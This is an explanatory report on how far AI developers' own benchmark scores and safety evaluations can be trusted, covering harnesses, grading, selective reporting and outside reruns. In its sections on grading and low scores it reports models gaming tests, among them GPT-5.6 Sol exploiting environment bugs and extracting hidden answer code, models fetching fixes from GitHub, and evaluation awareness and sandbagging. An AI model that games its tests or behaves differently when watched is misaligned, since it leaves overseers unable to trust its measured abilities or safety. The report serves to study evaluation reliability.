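# How far indicators controlled by AI developers can be independent and informative

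## What developers report about their models, and which parts they control

The companies that build large AI models also publish most of the figures outsiders use to judge those models. When Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind releases a model, it usually reports scores for coding, mathematics and science. It also reports tests of whether the model refuses dangerous requests, stays within the limits its users set, or could help someone build a weapon. Each of these numbers or grades is an indicator, meant to represent some property of a model or a company. An indicator is developer-controlled if the developer chooses the test, the settings, the model version or the grading, or decides whether to publish the result. Results from a model's own developer are first-party, and results from anyone else are third-party.

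### Where the figures appear, and who reads them

The longest of these publications is the system card (also called a model card or model report), in which a developer reports its tests of a model at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, is more than 200 pages long and covers seven areas, from cyberattack skills to the model's welfare. Some companies also keep a dashboard, a website that gathers such reports, such as OpenAI's Deployment Safety Hub. There, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has separate entries for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), hallucinations and obeying restrictions, among many others.

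Launch announcements carry a benchmark table, which compares the new model's scores on standard tests with those of its rivals. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* lists 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, against 57.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored higher on a related test of scientific work. Developers often take the rivals' scores in such tables from other sources. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic generally used figures from the other developers' own publications or from public leaderboards.

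Outsiders also publish scorecards, which are sets of indicators shown side by side, with or without a total. The comparison site Artificial Analysis runs ten tests and combines the results into a composite score, a single number calculated from several indicators by a stated rule. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* lists a score of 58 for the model, a median of 25 for comparable models, and a cost of $8,708.20 for running the tests. The composite is also a general capability score, one number that summarises a model's results across many capability tests.

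A firm choosing a coding assistant may need only the benchmark table. Regulators need the safety results, and Anthropic brings in external testers under its framework for complying with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers also use the same tests to decide whether to launch a model and with which safeguards. The guide to Evaluation Cards, a site that collects reported scores for thousands of models, advises policymakers to treat a company's safety score as a claim and not as an audited fact.

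### Seven points of control

Seven decisions lie between a model and a published figure, and a developer can make any of them.

1. The choice of test. A developer picks which properties to measure and may write the exercise itself. Anthropic compared Claude Mythos 5.2, its model of November 2026, with Opus 5.5 on a benchmark of its own that covers 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the results as 89.6% and 81.3%.
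2. The test data. A model that met the questions in training may simply recall the answers. In a correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the company disclosed that it had trained on both the public training puzzles and the public test puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark, having first mentioned only the training puzzles. The scores it reported came from a semi-private set on which it did not train.
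3. The harness, which is the software around a model during a test: prompts, tools, memory, number of attempts. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and note that scores can vary significantly with the prompts alone. An outside tester can hold the harness fixed. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists its three leading models under the same one, with Opus 5.5 at 87.64% and GPT-6 Astra at 87.27%.
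4. The model version. In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI generally treated that model's safety results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with more computation per answer. It tested Pro separately where it judged that the difference could matter.
5. The grader, the person or program that marks the answers. Developers increasingly use another AI model. According to Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic itself warns that such judges may overlook harmful content, favour long responses or prefer models from their own company.
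6. The pass mark. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argues that Anthropic made its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons harder to reach. The old wording covered any model that significantly helps attackers, while the new wording covers only one that can replace scarce, world-leading experts. Anthropic's system card called the change a clarification.
7. Publication. A developer can keep a result to itself. Selective reporting means publishing some of the results obtained, chosen after seeing them.

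Readers can seldom reconstruct these decisions. Only about 3% of the scores that Evaluation Cards has collected come with complete documentation of the set-up.

The decisions matter more when sales, reputation or regulation depend on the figure. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gaming an indicator means raising it without a matching rise in what it is meant to measure. A developer can do this without making a false statement, for example by tuning its harness to one benchmark and accurately reporting the resulting score.

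### Five figures for Claude Opus 5.5

Even for a single model, a developer controls some figures much more than others. The table shows this for five indicators from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 and the model's launch material. CB-1 and CB-2 are thresholds in Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk. CB-1 covers help with making known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making novel ones.

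| Indicator | What Anthropic decided | What others decided |
|---|---|---|
| 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Model version, settings, publication | The 66 tasks |
| About 85% fewer attempts to get past set limits than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 | Scenarios, harness, grading, comparison models, publication | Nothing |
| CB-1 reached, CB-2 not reached | Both thresholds, choice of tests, final judgement | External testers' findings, as an input |
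| No sustained doubling of the pace of AI development | The 2× mark, internal measures, outside access | Tasks for a separate outside test |
| Lowest refusal rate on malicious requests to an agent | Test conditions, comparison models, publication | Nothing mentioned in the card's summary |

Of these indicators, Anthropic had the least control over Terminal-Bench. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* describes a task set that its makers revise as models get better at it. For version 4.0 they removed eight tasks and rewrote 20. But the set has only 66 tasks. If they count equally, each is worth about 1.5 percentage points, and the 8.5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra comes to between five and six tasks.

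The 85% figure is at the other extreme. It comes from an automated audit of about 2,000 scenarios (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, 2026). *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the audit as the company's most comprehensive alignment test. The remaining attempts were all of low severity, and the model itself disclosed them (Mynavi News, *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減*, 2026). This may well be a real improvement. But Anthropic built both the audit and the two models compared, so all three results would miss any kind of misbehaviour that the audit's designers did not think of.

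Whether a model meets the doubling threshold depends heavily on the pass mark. Anthropic found no sustained doubling for Opus 5.5, but the measurement for its successor was close to the threshold. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* cites an estimate of 1.88 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and adds that 32 of 100 re-estimates reached 2 or more. Anthropic concluded at release that the model did not double its progress, and thezvi replied that nobody could rule out a doubling on those numbers. Both readings fit the estimate. They differ over who carries the burden of proof, which Anthropic settled when it worded the test. According to the same account, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing a day after the release that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

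Anthropic published an unflattering result about Opus 5.5. In a test of security tasks, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested, though it also helped most often with legitimate and dual-use tasks. These two goals may conflict, so that a developer can improve one only by worsening the other. The two rates for one model don't show whether Anthropic made such a trade-off or could have improved one rate without worsening the other. Anthropic also ran the test without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so the refusal rate applies to the model alone and not to the product customers use.

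### Three senses of independence

Two indicators can be independent in three senses. Statistical independence means that knowing one indicator does not help predict the other, or P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). Methodological independence means that the two do not share a test method, a grader or a data source, so their errors are unlikely to coincide. Institutional independence means that whoever produces the indicator does not depend on the developer for funds, access or permission to publish.

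In practice, an evaluation can have more methodological than institutional independence. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, examined whether Opus 5.5 could dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR chose the five tasks it used, so its capability testing was fairly independent of Anthropic's internal measures. It had less institutional independence. METR took no payment, but it relied on ten business days of access granted by Anthropic, which could also review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. The terms were tighter for GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before it could post its findings.

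Terminal-Bench 4.0 is one of the ten tests in the Artificial Analysis index, and it also appears in Anthropic's launch table. If a firm with no ties to Anthropic reran it and got the same score, that would be good evidence that Anthropic reported its result honestly. It wouldn't show that the 66 tasks measure what they should, because a faulty task would distort both scores in the same way.

Unlike the other kinds of dependence, statistical dependence need not be a fault. Two accurate thermometers in the same room should agree. Dependence is harmful when indicators agree because they share an error, for instance when the same AI judge grades two safety tests and gives long answers higher scores on both.

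### When a result is informative

A result is informative about a claim if it would be noticeably more likely were the claim true than were it false. The likelihood ratio measures this. For the claim that a model is safe:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{unsafe})}$$

A reader's new odds should be their earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. Suppose 90% of safe models would pass some test and 45% of unsafe ones would. The ratio is then 2, so a pass doubles the odds that the model is safe. A reader who began at 50%, or even odds, moves to about 67%. One who began at 20%, or odds of one to four, moves to odds of one to two, about 33%. If every model passes a test, the ratio is 1 and a pass should not change the reader's odds, however difficult the test looks.

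The ratio can fall without any misconduct by the developer. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. If unsafe models often recognize the test and behave well during it, their pass rate might rise from 45% to 80%. The ratio would then fall to 1.125, and the reader who started at 50% would end at 53%.

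Methodological independence matters for the same reason. If a model passes two tests and each pass has a likelihood ratio of 2, the combined ratio is 4 only if the tests' errors are independent given whether the model is safe. If the same flaw lets an unsafe model pass both tests, the second pass adds little evidence.

Developer control therefore makes an indicator less informative only to the extent that it makes a good result more likely for a bad model. If a developer fixed all seven decisions before seeing any results, and would have published a failure, its figure could be as informative as anyone else's. Outsiders usually cannot check whether a developer met these conditions.

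### The case for first-party figures

Developers can see things that nobody else can. For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reviewed training data, examined the model's internal workings, and monitored its own staff's use of the model, where it found the model working around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. An outsider with ten days of access could not have produced that figure. Developers also know which version of a system they are testing, and they can test during training, early enough to fix faults before release. Speed matters somewhat when releases are this close together: Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, Opus 5.5 three weeks later, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

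Developers also report bad news about their models. Anthropic lowered one score in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 from 70.7% to 70.6% and recorded the change in a changelog, though no customer would have noticed the difference. In the Fable 5.1 card, the company raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, and thezvi credits it for that decision in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Such admissions are strong evidence because a developer has little reason to invent them.

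Outside review suggests that a developer's own safety work can reach the right conclusion and still be incomplete. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, METR knew of mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and it suspected that the model's awareness of being evaluated had weakened the results.

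Developers have a conflict of interest because the company that sets the threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it also sells the model, and stands to lose if the answer is yes. In a post quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic explains that calling a model safer than its predecessor means it "scored better on a set of evals someone built". For most safety figures in a system card, the evals were built by people who work for the developer.

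## How test settings, model versions and grading move a score

Two honest evaluators can run the same test on the same model and publish different scores because they chose different settings. The difference is usually a few points on a multiple-choice test, but it can be tens of points on agentic tests, where the model works through many steps with tools.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people, who can solve all the games. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that makes the test, ran GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it acts.

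| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best results were 62.7% and 99.9%, and the higher score cost less to produce ($18,817 against $26,098). The harnesses differ in what information they preserve for the model. Under the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record of a long game.

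OpenAI had discovered how much test settings matter five weeks before Astra's launch, when it looked into a score of 7.8% for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after each move, so the model had to figure out the game again every time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. With both settings changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

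The settings also interact. Changing the reasoning effort moves Astra's score by up to 45 points under the Standard harness and by about three under the adapter. Astra scores 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" than with the Standard harness at full effort. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since ARC Prize uses a single run instead of averaging several.

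Which score to use depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the adapter to see how a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. Customers who use Astra in OpenAI's own products get those features, so 99.9% may be closer to the performance they are paying for. A harness can also raise a score by supplying much of the solution to a particular game. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-crafted harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. This probably doesn't explain Astra's score, because retained reasoning and condensed records are general features with no game-specific information built in.

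OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 99.9% for Astra next to 7.8% for Sol. A footnote describes Astra's harness but doesn't mention that Sol's figure came from a different one. The news site TNW repeated the comparison in its launch coverage and later corrected it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like scores as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. That is still an eightfold improvement, but OpenAI's table exaggerated its size.

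### How much a harness usually matters

A gap of 37 points is unusual. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models through three coding harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed, which most earlier comparisons had not done. Their main test was SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix problems in real software projects. On its 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did running the same harness again. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than five points in eight of twelve comparisons between harnesses.

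Their exceptions point in opposite directions. With Qwen3.8-27B, a harness called OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points. The deficit was associated with answers that hit the output limit, which OpenCode did not continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led the most minimal harness by 14 points. So subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct for a harness's effect.

Other comparisons have found larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a 2026 position paper, cites Claude Opus 4.5 at 45.9% on a harder coding test under a standardized harness and 55.4% under Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long multilingual tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in OpenAI's Codex, while GLM-5.1's score stayed within one point across harnesses. But *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models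 under three harnesses and found the same ranking each time. Some of the larger gaps probably include noise between reruns, since Liu and Han cite ten runs of one unchanged set-up whose scores spread by up to six points.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, gives a rough estimate of what developers gain on coding by using their own harness. It puts developers' reported scores 2–4% above the best open-source results for Claude and Gemini models of the same generation, and attributes the difference to choices such as prompt design and computing power, not to the models. Taken together, the evidence most likely means that a good harness usually adds a few points, and far more when the alternative takes away something the model needs, such as its memory or room to finish an answer.

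### Attempts, effort and computing power

Developers also decide how many attempts a model gets. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. For Sol the figures were 55.9% and 68.7%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

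$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

For Sol, with $p = 0.559$ and $k = 4$, that comes to 96%. The real figure is far lower because Sol kept failing the same tasks. Extra attempts therefore help much more when a model fails by chance than when it lacks the skill. They also change what a score means for a user, who may be unable to tell which of four answers is correct.

OpenAI's launch table gives each model's highest score at any effort level. This is common, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmark results, does the same for its own index of capabilities. The aim is to capture the most a model can do, although the highest of several scores also partly reflects luck. The highest score is misleading if customers can't buy the setting that produced it. According to TNW, citing Fortune, OpenAI raised Sol's score on a new hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5% after publication, using a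 result from an effort level that customers could not buy. That change made Astra's lead look smaller, so it's a poor example of self-promotion, but most of the other edits favoured Astra.

The memory and processing power available during a test can change a model's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that ran one Claude model on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks with the same harness, changing only the limits on these resources. The score was six points higher under the loosest limits than under the tightest. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, it let the model use approaches that were impossible under tighter limits, such as installing large software packages. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below three points unless the set-ups are documented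 and match.

### The version that evaluators test

The model in a table of test scores may differ from the one a customer uses. OpenAI says it tested its GPT models in its research environment or through its API, the interface for software developers, where system prompts and tools can differ from those in ChatGPT.

Outside evaluators usually reach a model over the internet, and for open models they must choose among several hosting companies. Epoch AI sent the same test questions to the same models through different hosts and got different scores. Some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, which counted as failures. One host, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the effort setting for an OpenAI open model, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point gap on one agentic test between its own interface and the standard one.

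Mistakes like these mostly lower a score, so when a third party reports a lower score than the developer, it may simply have run the model badly.

### Grading, and what to do about cheating

Grading rules can change a score even when the answers stay the same. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each, random guessing scores 25%. Epoch AI measured 15% for the model Yi-34B-Chat because Epoch's grader gave no points to answers in the wrong format. When an AI model grades the answers, the choice of grader is another setting. OpenAI reran Anthropic's models on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, and graded them with its own GPT-5.4. OpenAI says this is the test's intended procedure, but it means that OpenAI's model graded a competitor's models.

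Evaluators also have to decide what to do when a model cheats. In June 2026 METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, and Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

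| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts that roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but without a robust measurement of its own, it relied partly on developer-controlled indicators, in this case other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it.

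An evaluator who doesn't check for cheating counts it as success. In Liu and Han's early runs, the models had web access, and in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, they fetched the actual fix from GitHub, which hosts the projects. Liu and Han discarded those runs and removed web access. If they had not checked, they would have published higher scores without knowing they were inflated.

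### When a low score is the good news

Developers want high scores on the abilities they sell, but a low score can be more convenient for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons, because a high one may trigger extra safeguards or delay a release. Every setting that can raise a score can also keep it down. A low score from a test with a poor harness, little reasoning and one attempt may mean that the model is harmless, or only that the test did not bring out what the model can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform, points out that underestimating a model's ability to cause harm could lead a developer to release it with fewer safeguards than it needs.

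OpenAI's investigation of Sol shows why the incentive matters. Researchers saw a surprisingly low score on a prominent test, read through the model's attempts and found two bad harness settings. Fixing them raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%. A company has no commercial reason to look for similar mistakes when a model scores low on a bioweapons test. If Sol's scores had come from a dangerous-capability test with an alarm threshold of 30%, the bad settings would have kept it from triggering the alarm.

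The same reversal applies to cheating. Counting it as failure, which gives 11.3 hours, is cautious if the question is whether a customer can rely on the model for legitimate work, but lenient if the question is what the model could do when it ignores the rules. A model that finds and exploits a flaw in its test environment has shown some skill, though perhaps not the skill the task was meant to measure. Counting every exploit as a success would overstate the model's ability, since a bug in a test may have no equivalent outside it.

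There is better evidence that developers have an incentive to test weakly than that they act on it. OpenAI removed Astra's production safeguards for some of its hacking tests, reported a perfect score on one of them, ExploitBench, and placed the model in its highest category of cyber risk. OpenAI can also sell hacking skill to companies that defend networks, so it had a commercial reason to report high scores as well as low ones. For the tests of Sol, METR received a version without the usual safeguards, access to the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness, all of which make it easier to bring out a model's full ability. These examples don't rule out weak testing elsewhere, and outsiders can't tell whether a score is low because the testers made too little effort or because the model can't do the task.

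### What outside reruns have found

Epoch AI checked developers' scores on GPQA Diamond by repeating the test and comparing the results, using the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight companies. It treated its own result as the true score and divided the gap between the developer's score and its own by the standard error (a measure of how far a result may be off by chance) to see whether the gap was larger than chance would explain.

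| Model | Reported score | Epoch's score | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

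No gap was statistically significant, and the average was about +0.7 points. This is good evidence against large, routine exaggeration on a well-known test. Mistral had published no score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral endorsed. Without the Mistral row, the average gap is +1.1 points and six of the seven remaining gaps are positive. This may reflect a small tilt in the developers' favour, but that average has a standard error of about one point even if the errors are independent.

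The comparison could not have detected modest exaggeration. With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, a reported score had to be off by roughly 4 to 6 points to count as significant. If a developer had inflated its score by three points and the standard error was 2.7, the test would have detected it only about one time in five. One model per company is also a small sample. Epoch AI found a much larger gap for an older model outside the table, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic claimed 65%, while Epoch's average over 16 runs was 55%, give or take three points. Developers also want to do well on GPQA Diamond, so the results don't show whether they try hard enough on tests where a high score would be bad news.

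A much broader audit, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), analysed the collection behind the site of the same name, which in June 2026 held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers had no other party's result to compare it with. Of the 181 groups in which several organisations had scored the same model on the same measure, 94 (51.9%) had scores that differed by more than 5% of the scale.

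The 51.9% figure falls to 7.2% when calculated across all model-benchmark combinations with several reporters, probably because most of them had no matching scores to compare. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for sampling noise. Many of the gaps may have nothing to do with developers. For GPT-5 on a mathematics test, reported scores ran from 84.7% on the website LLM Stats to 98.9% at Artificial Analysis, neither of which makes the model. The audit also lists Llama 3.2 at both 20.9% and 61.8% on one test, with the scores coming from two outside organisations. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the database may have matched two different models under one name. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that errors in matching names can inflate the number of disagreements.

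Nearly 94% of results in the database lack the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and no result for an agentic test includes the plan and limits of the evaluation. In 180 cases where a developer and an outsider both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers' entries included none. Some developers may have given these details in documents that never reached the database. Agentic benchmarks, where the harness matters most, were also the most likely to have results only from the developer (15.1%, against 0.8% for safety benchmarks).

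Epoch's reruns and the audit can both be right because they made different comparisons. Epoch compared prominent models on a simple test, under settings it controlled. The audit covered whatever scores people had published, including agentic tests and disagreements between outsiders. Every gap in Epoch's table falls below the audit's 5% threshold, while the ten-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would exceed it. Epoch believes different settings caused that gap, but it couldn't identify which ones because evaluators often don't report the prompt and temperature they used.

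## Which results are published, and what silence means

An outsider can rerun a test that a developer has published, but not one the developer never mentioned. To find what is missing, someone other than the developer has to list what the developer could have reported.

### Gaps in reporting on social impact

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined reporting on matters such as bias, privacy and energy use. They gathered 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 sources published after release. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 came from developers, and 20 contained results from both. Annotators scored the reports and later sources from 0 to 3 on seven dimensions. A 0 means nothing was reported on that dimension, 1 means a vague mention, 2 means a concrete result with little about the method, and 3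 means enough detail to make sense of the result. The scores measure detail, so a developer can earn a 3 with a poor test or an embarrassing result.

| Dimension | Release reports with nothing on it | Third-party entries |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50.0% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 53.8% | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 58.6% | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65.1% | 386 |
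| Bias and stereotypes | 67.2% | 465 |
| Privacy | 82.8% | 162 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 91.9% | 0 |

First-party entries averaged 0.77 and third-party entries 2.64, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to developers. The researchers scored each developer's release report on all seven dimensions, giving a zero for any it omitted. They found third-party studies by searching for work on each dimension, so a study of bias gets no zero for not covering energy use. Without the zeros, the first-party average is about 1.8, calculated from the study's published counts. Developers therefore do give less detail when they report on a dimension, but more than half of the gap comes from dimensions they don't report on.

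Reporting on environmental costs has clearly declined. Its average score fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released three years later. The evidence for a general decline is weaker. The average across all seven dimensions dropped from 0.69 in early 2024 to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, but rose to 0.66 in the next quarter. The mix of companies also changes each quarter, and one or two thorough reports can move the average.

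Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. Some blamed a lack of good methods, especially for privacy and labour. Others said that developers choose what to evaluate and report. One said evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. On the environment, another said companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Ten interviews are too few to show how common each reason is. A missing result may mean that the developer had no good test or that it disliked the answer, and readers can't tell which.

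### Tests for chemical and biological weapons

Several developers have publicly committed to testing whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting such tests, because many reports gave outsiders too little information to judge the tests' quality. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies these criteria to three reports, chosen because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025: those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed and colleagues invited the companies to dispute the assessments before publication.

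Even these reports left out a lot. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. The Gemini report compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of the tests. The o3 report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology test with one correct answer per question. The test's makers later ran both models on their harder version, which requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, but a reader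 could not have known that the harder one would show an improvement.

None of the three reports specified what results would have overturned the developer's conclusion. Critics made the same complaint in 2025 about safety reports in general. OpenAI, for example, described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. o3 matched or beat the human experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, and OpenAI didn't explain why these results fell short of its danger threshold. An announcement that a model is "below the threshold" is uninformative if the developer would have made it whatever the results were.

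This has improved in at least one area. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is numerical (a doubling of the pace of progress), so outsiders such as thezvi could check the company's conclusion against its own estimate. Outside review has also become more regular. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two risk-assessment exercises in 2026, as well as reviews of developers' own assessments. Neither change means that reports on biological tests now state what result would have counted as dangerous. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is still a verbal description, which leaves much more room for judgement than a number.

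### The best of 27 variants

Leaving out results can mislead even if every published number is accurate. Suppose a developer trains $k$ variants of a model that are all equally good, tests each one once and publishes only the highest score. Each score is the true value plus some luck with standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, the published score then exceeds the true value by

$$\sigma \, m_k$$

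where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two variants, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27. Most of the gain comes from the first few variants, so a developer doesn't need 27 of them to benefit.

The formula assumes that each variant's luck is independent. Variants that answer the same fixed questions tend to get the same ones wrong, which makes the gain smaller. If their scores have correlation $\rho$, the expected gain is

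$$\sigma \sqrt{1-\rho}\; m_k$$

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation in a family of closely related models. They got 0.46 when they allowed for chance in the choice of individual questions, and 0.92 when they allowed for chance in the choice of whole subjects. The gain from 27 variants would be about 1.5 standard deviations with the first correlation and 0.6 with the second. Ordinary noise was a bigger problem than selection on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In their audit of 394 claims that one model there was better than the next one down, 391 lacked statistical support even before any allowance for hidden variants.

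Noise also inflates the top score when each developer enters only one model, because a lucky model is more likely to come first. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated corrections of 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points for the top-ranked model across 14 benchmarks.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The number 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of Chatbot Arena. On this website, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into ratings. The researchers analysed two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. To find private entries, they collected another 5,800 contests between January and March 2025, along with the models' answers about their own identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama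 4, ten from Google and none from academic labs. Some of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site.

They also tested the effect of multiple entries directly. They submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling the site, and it received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

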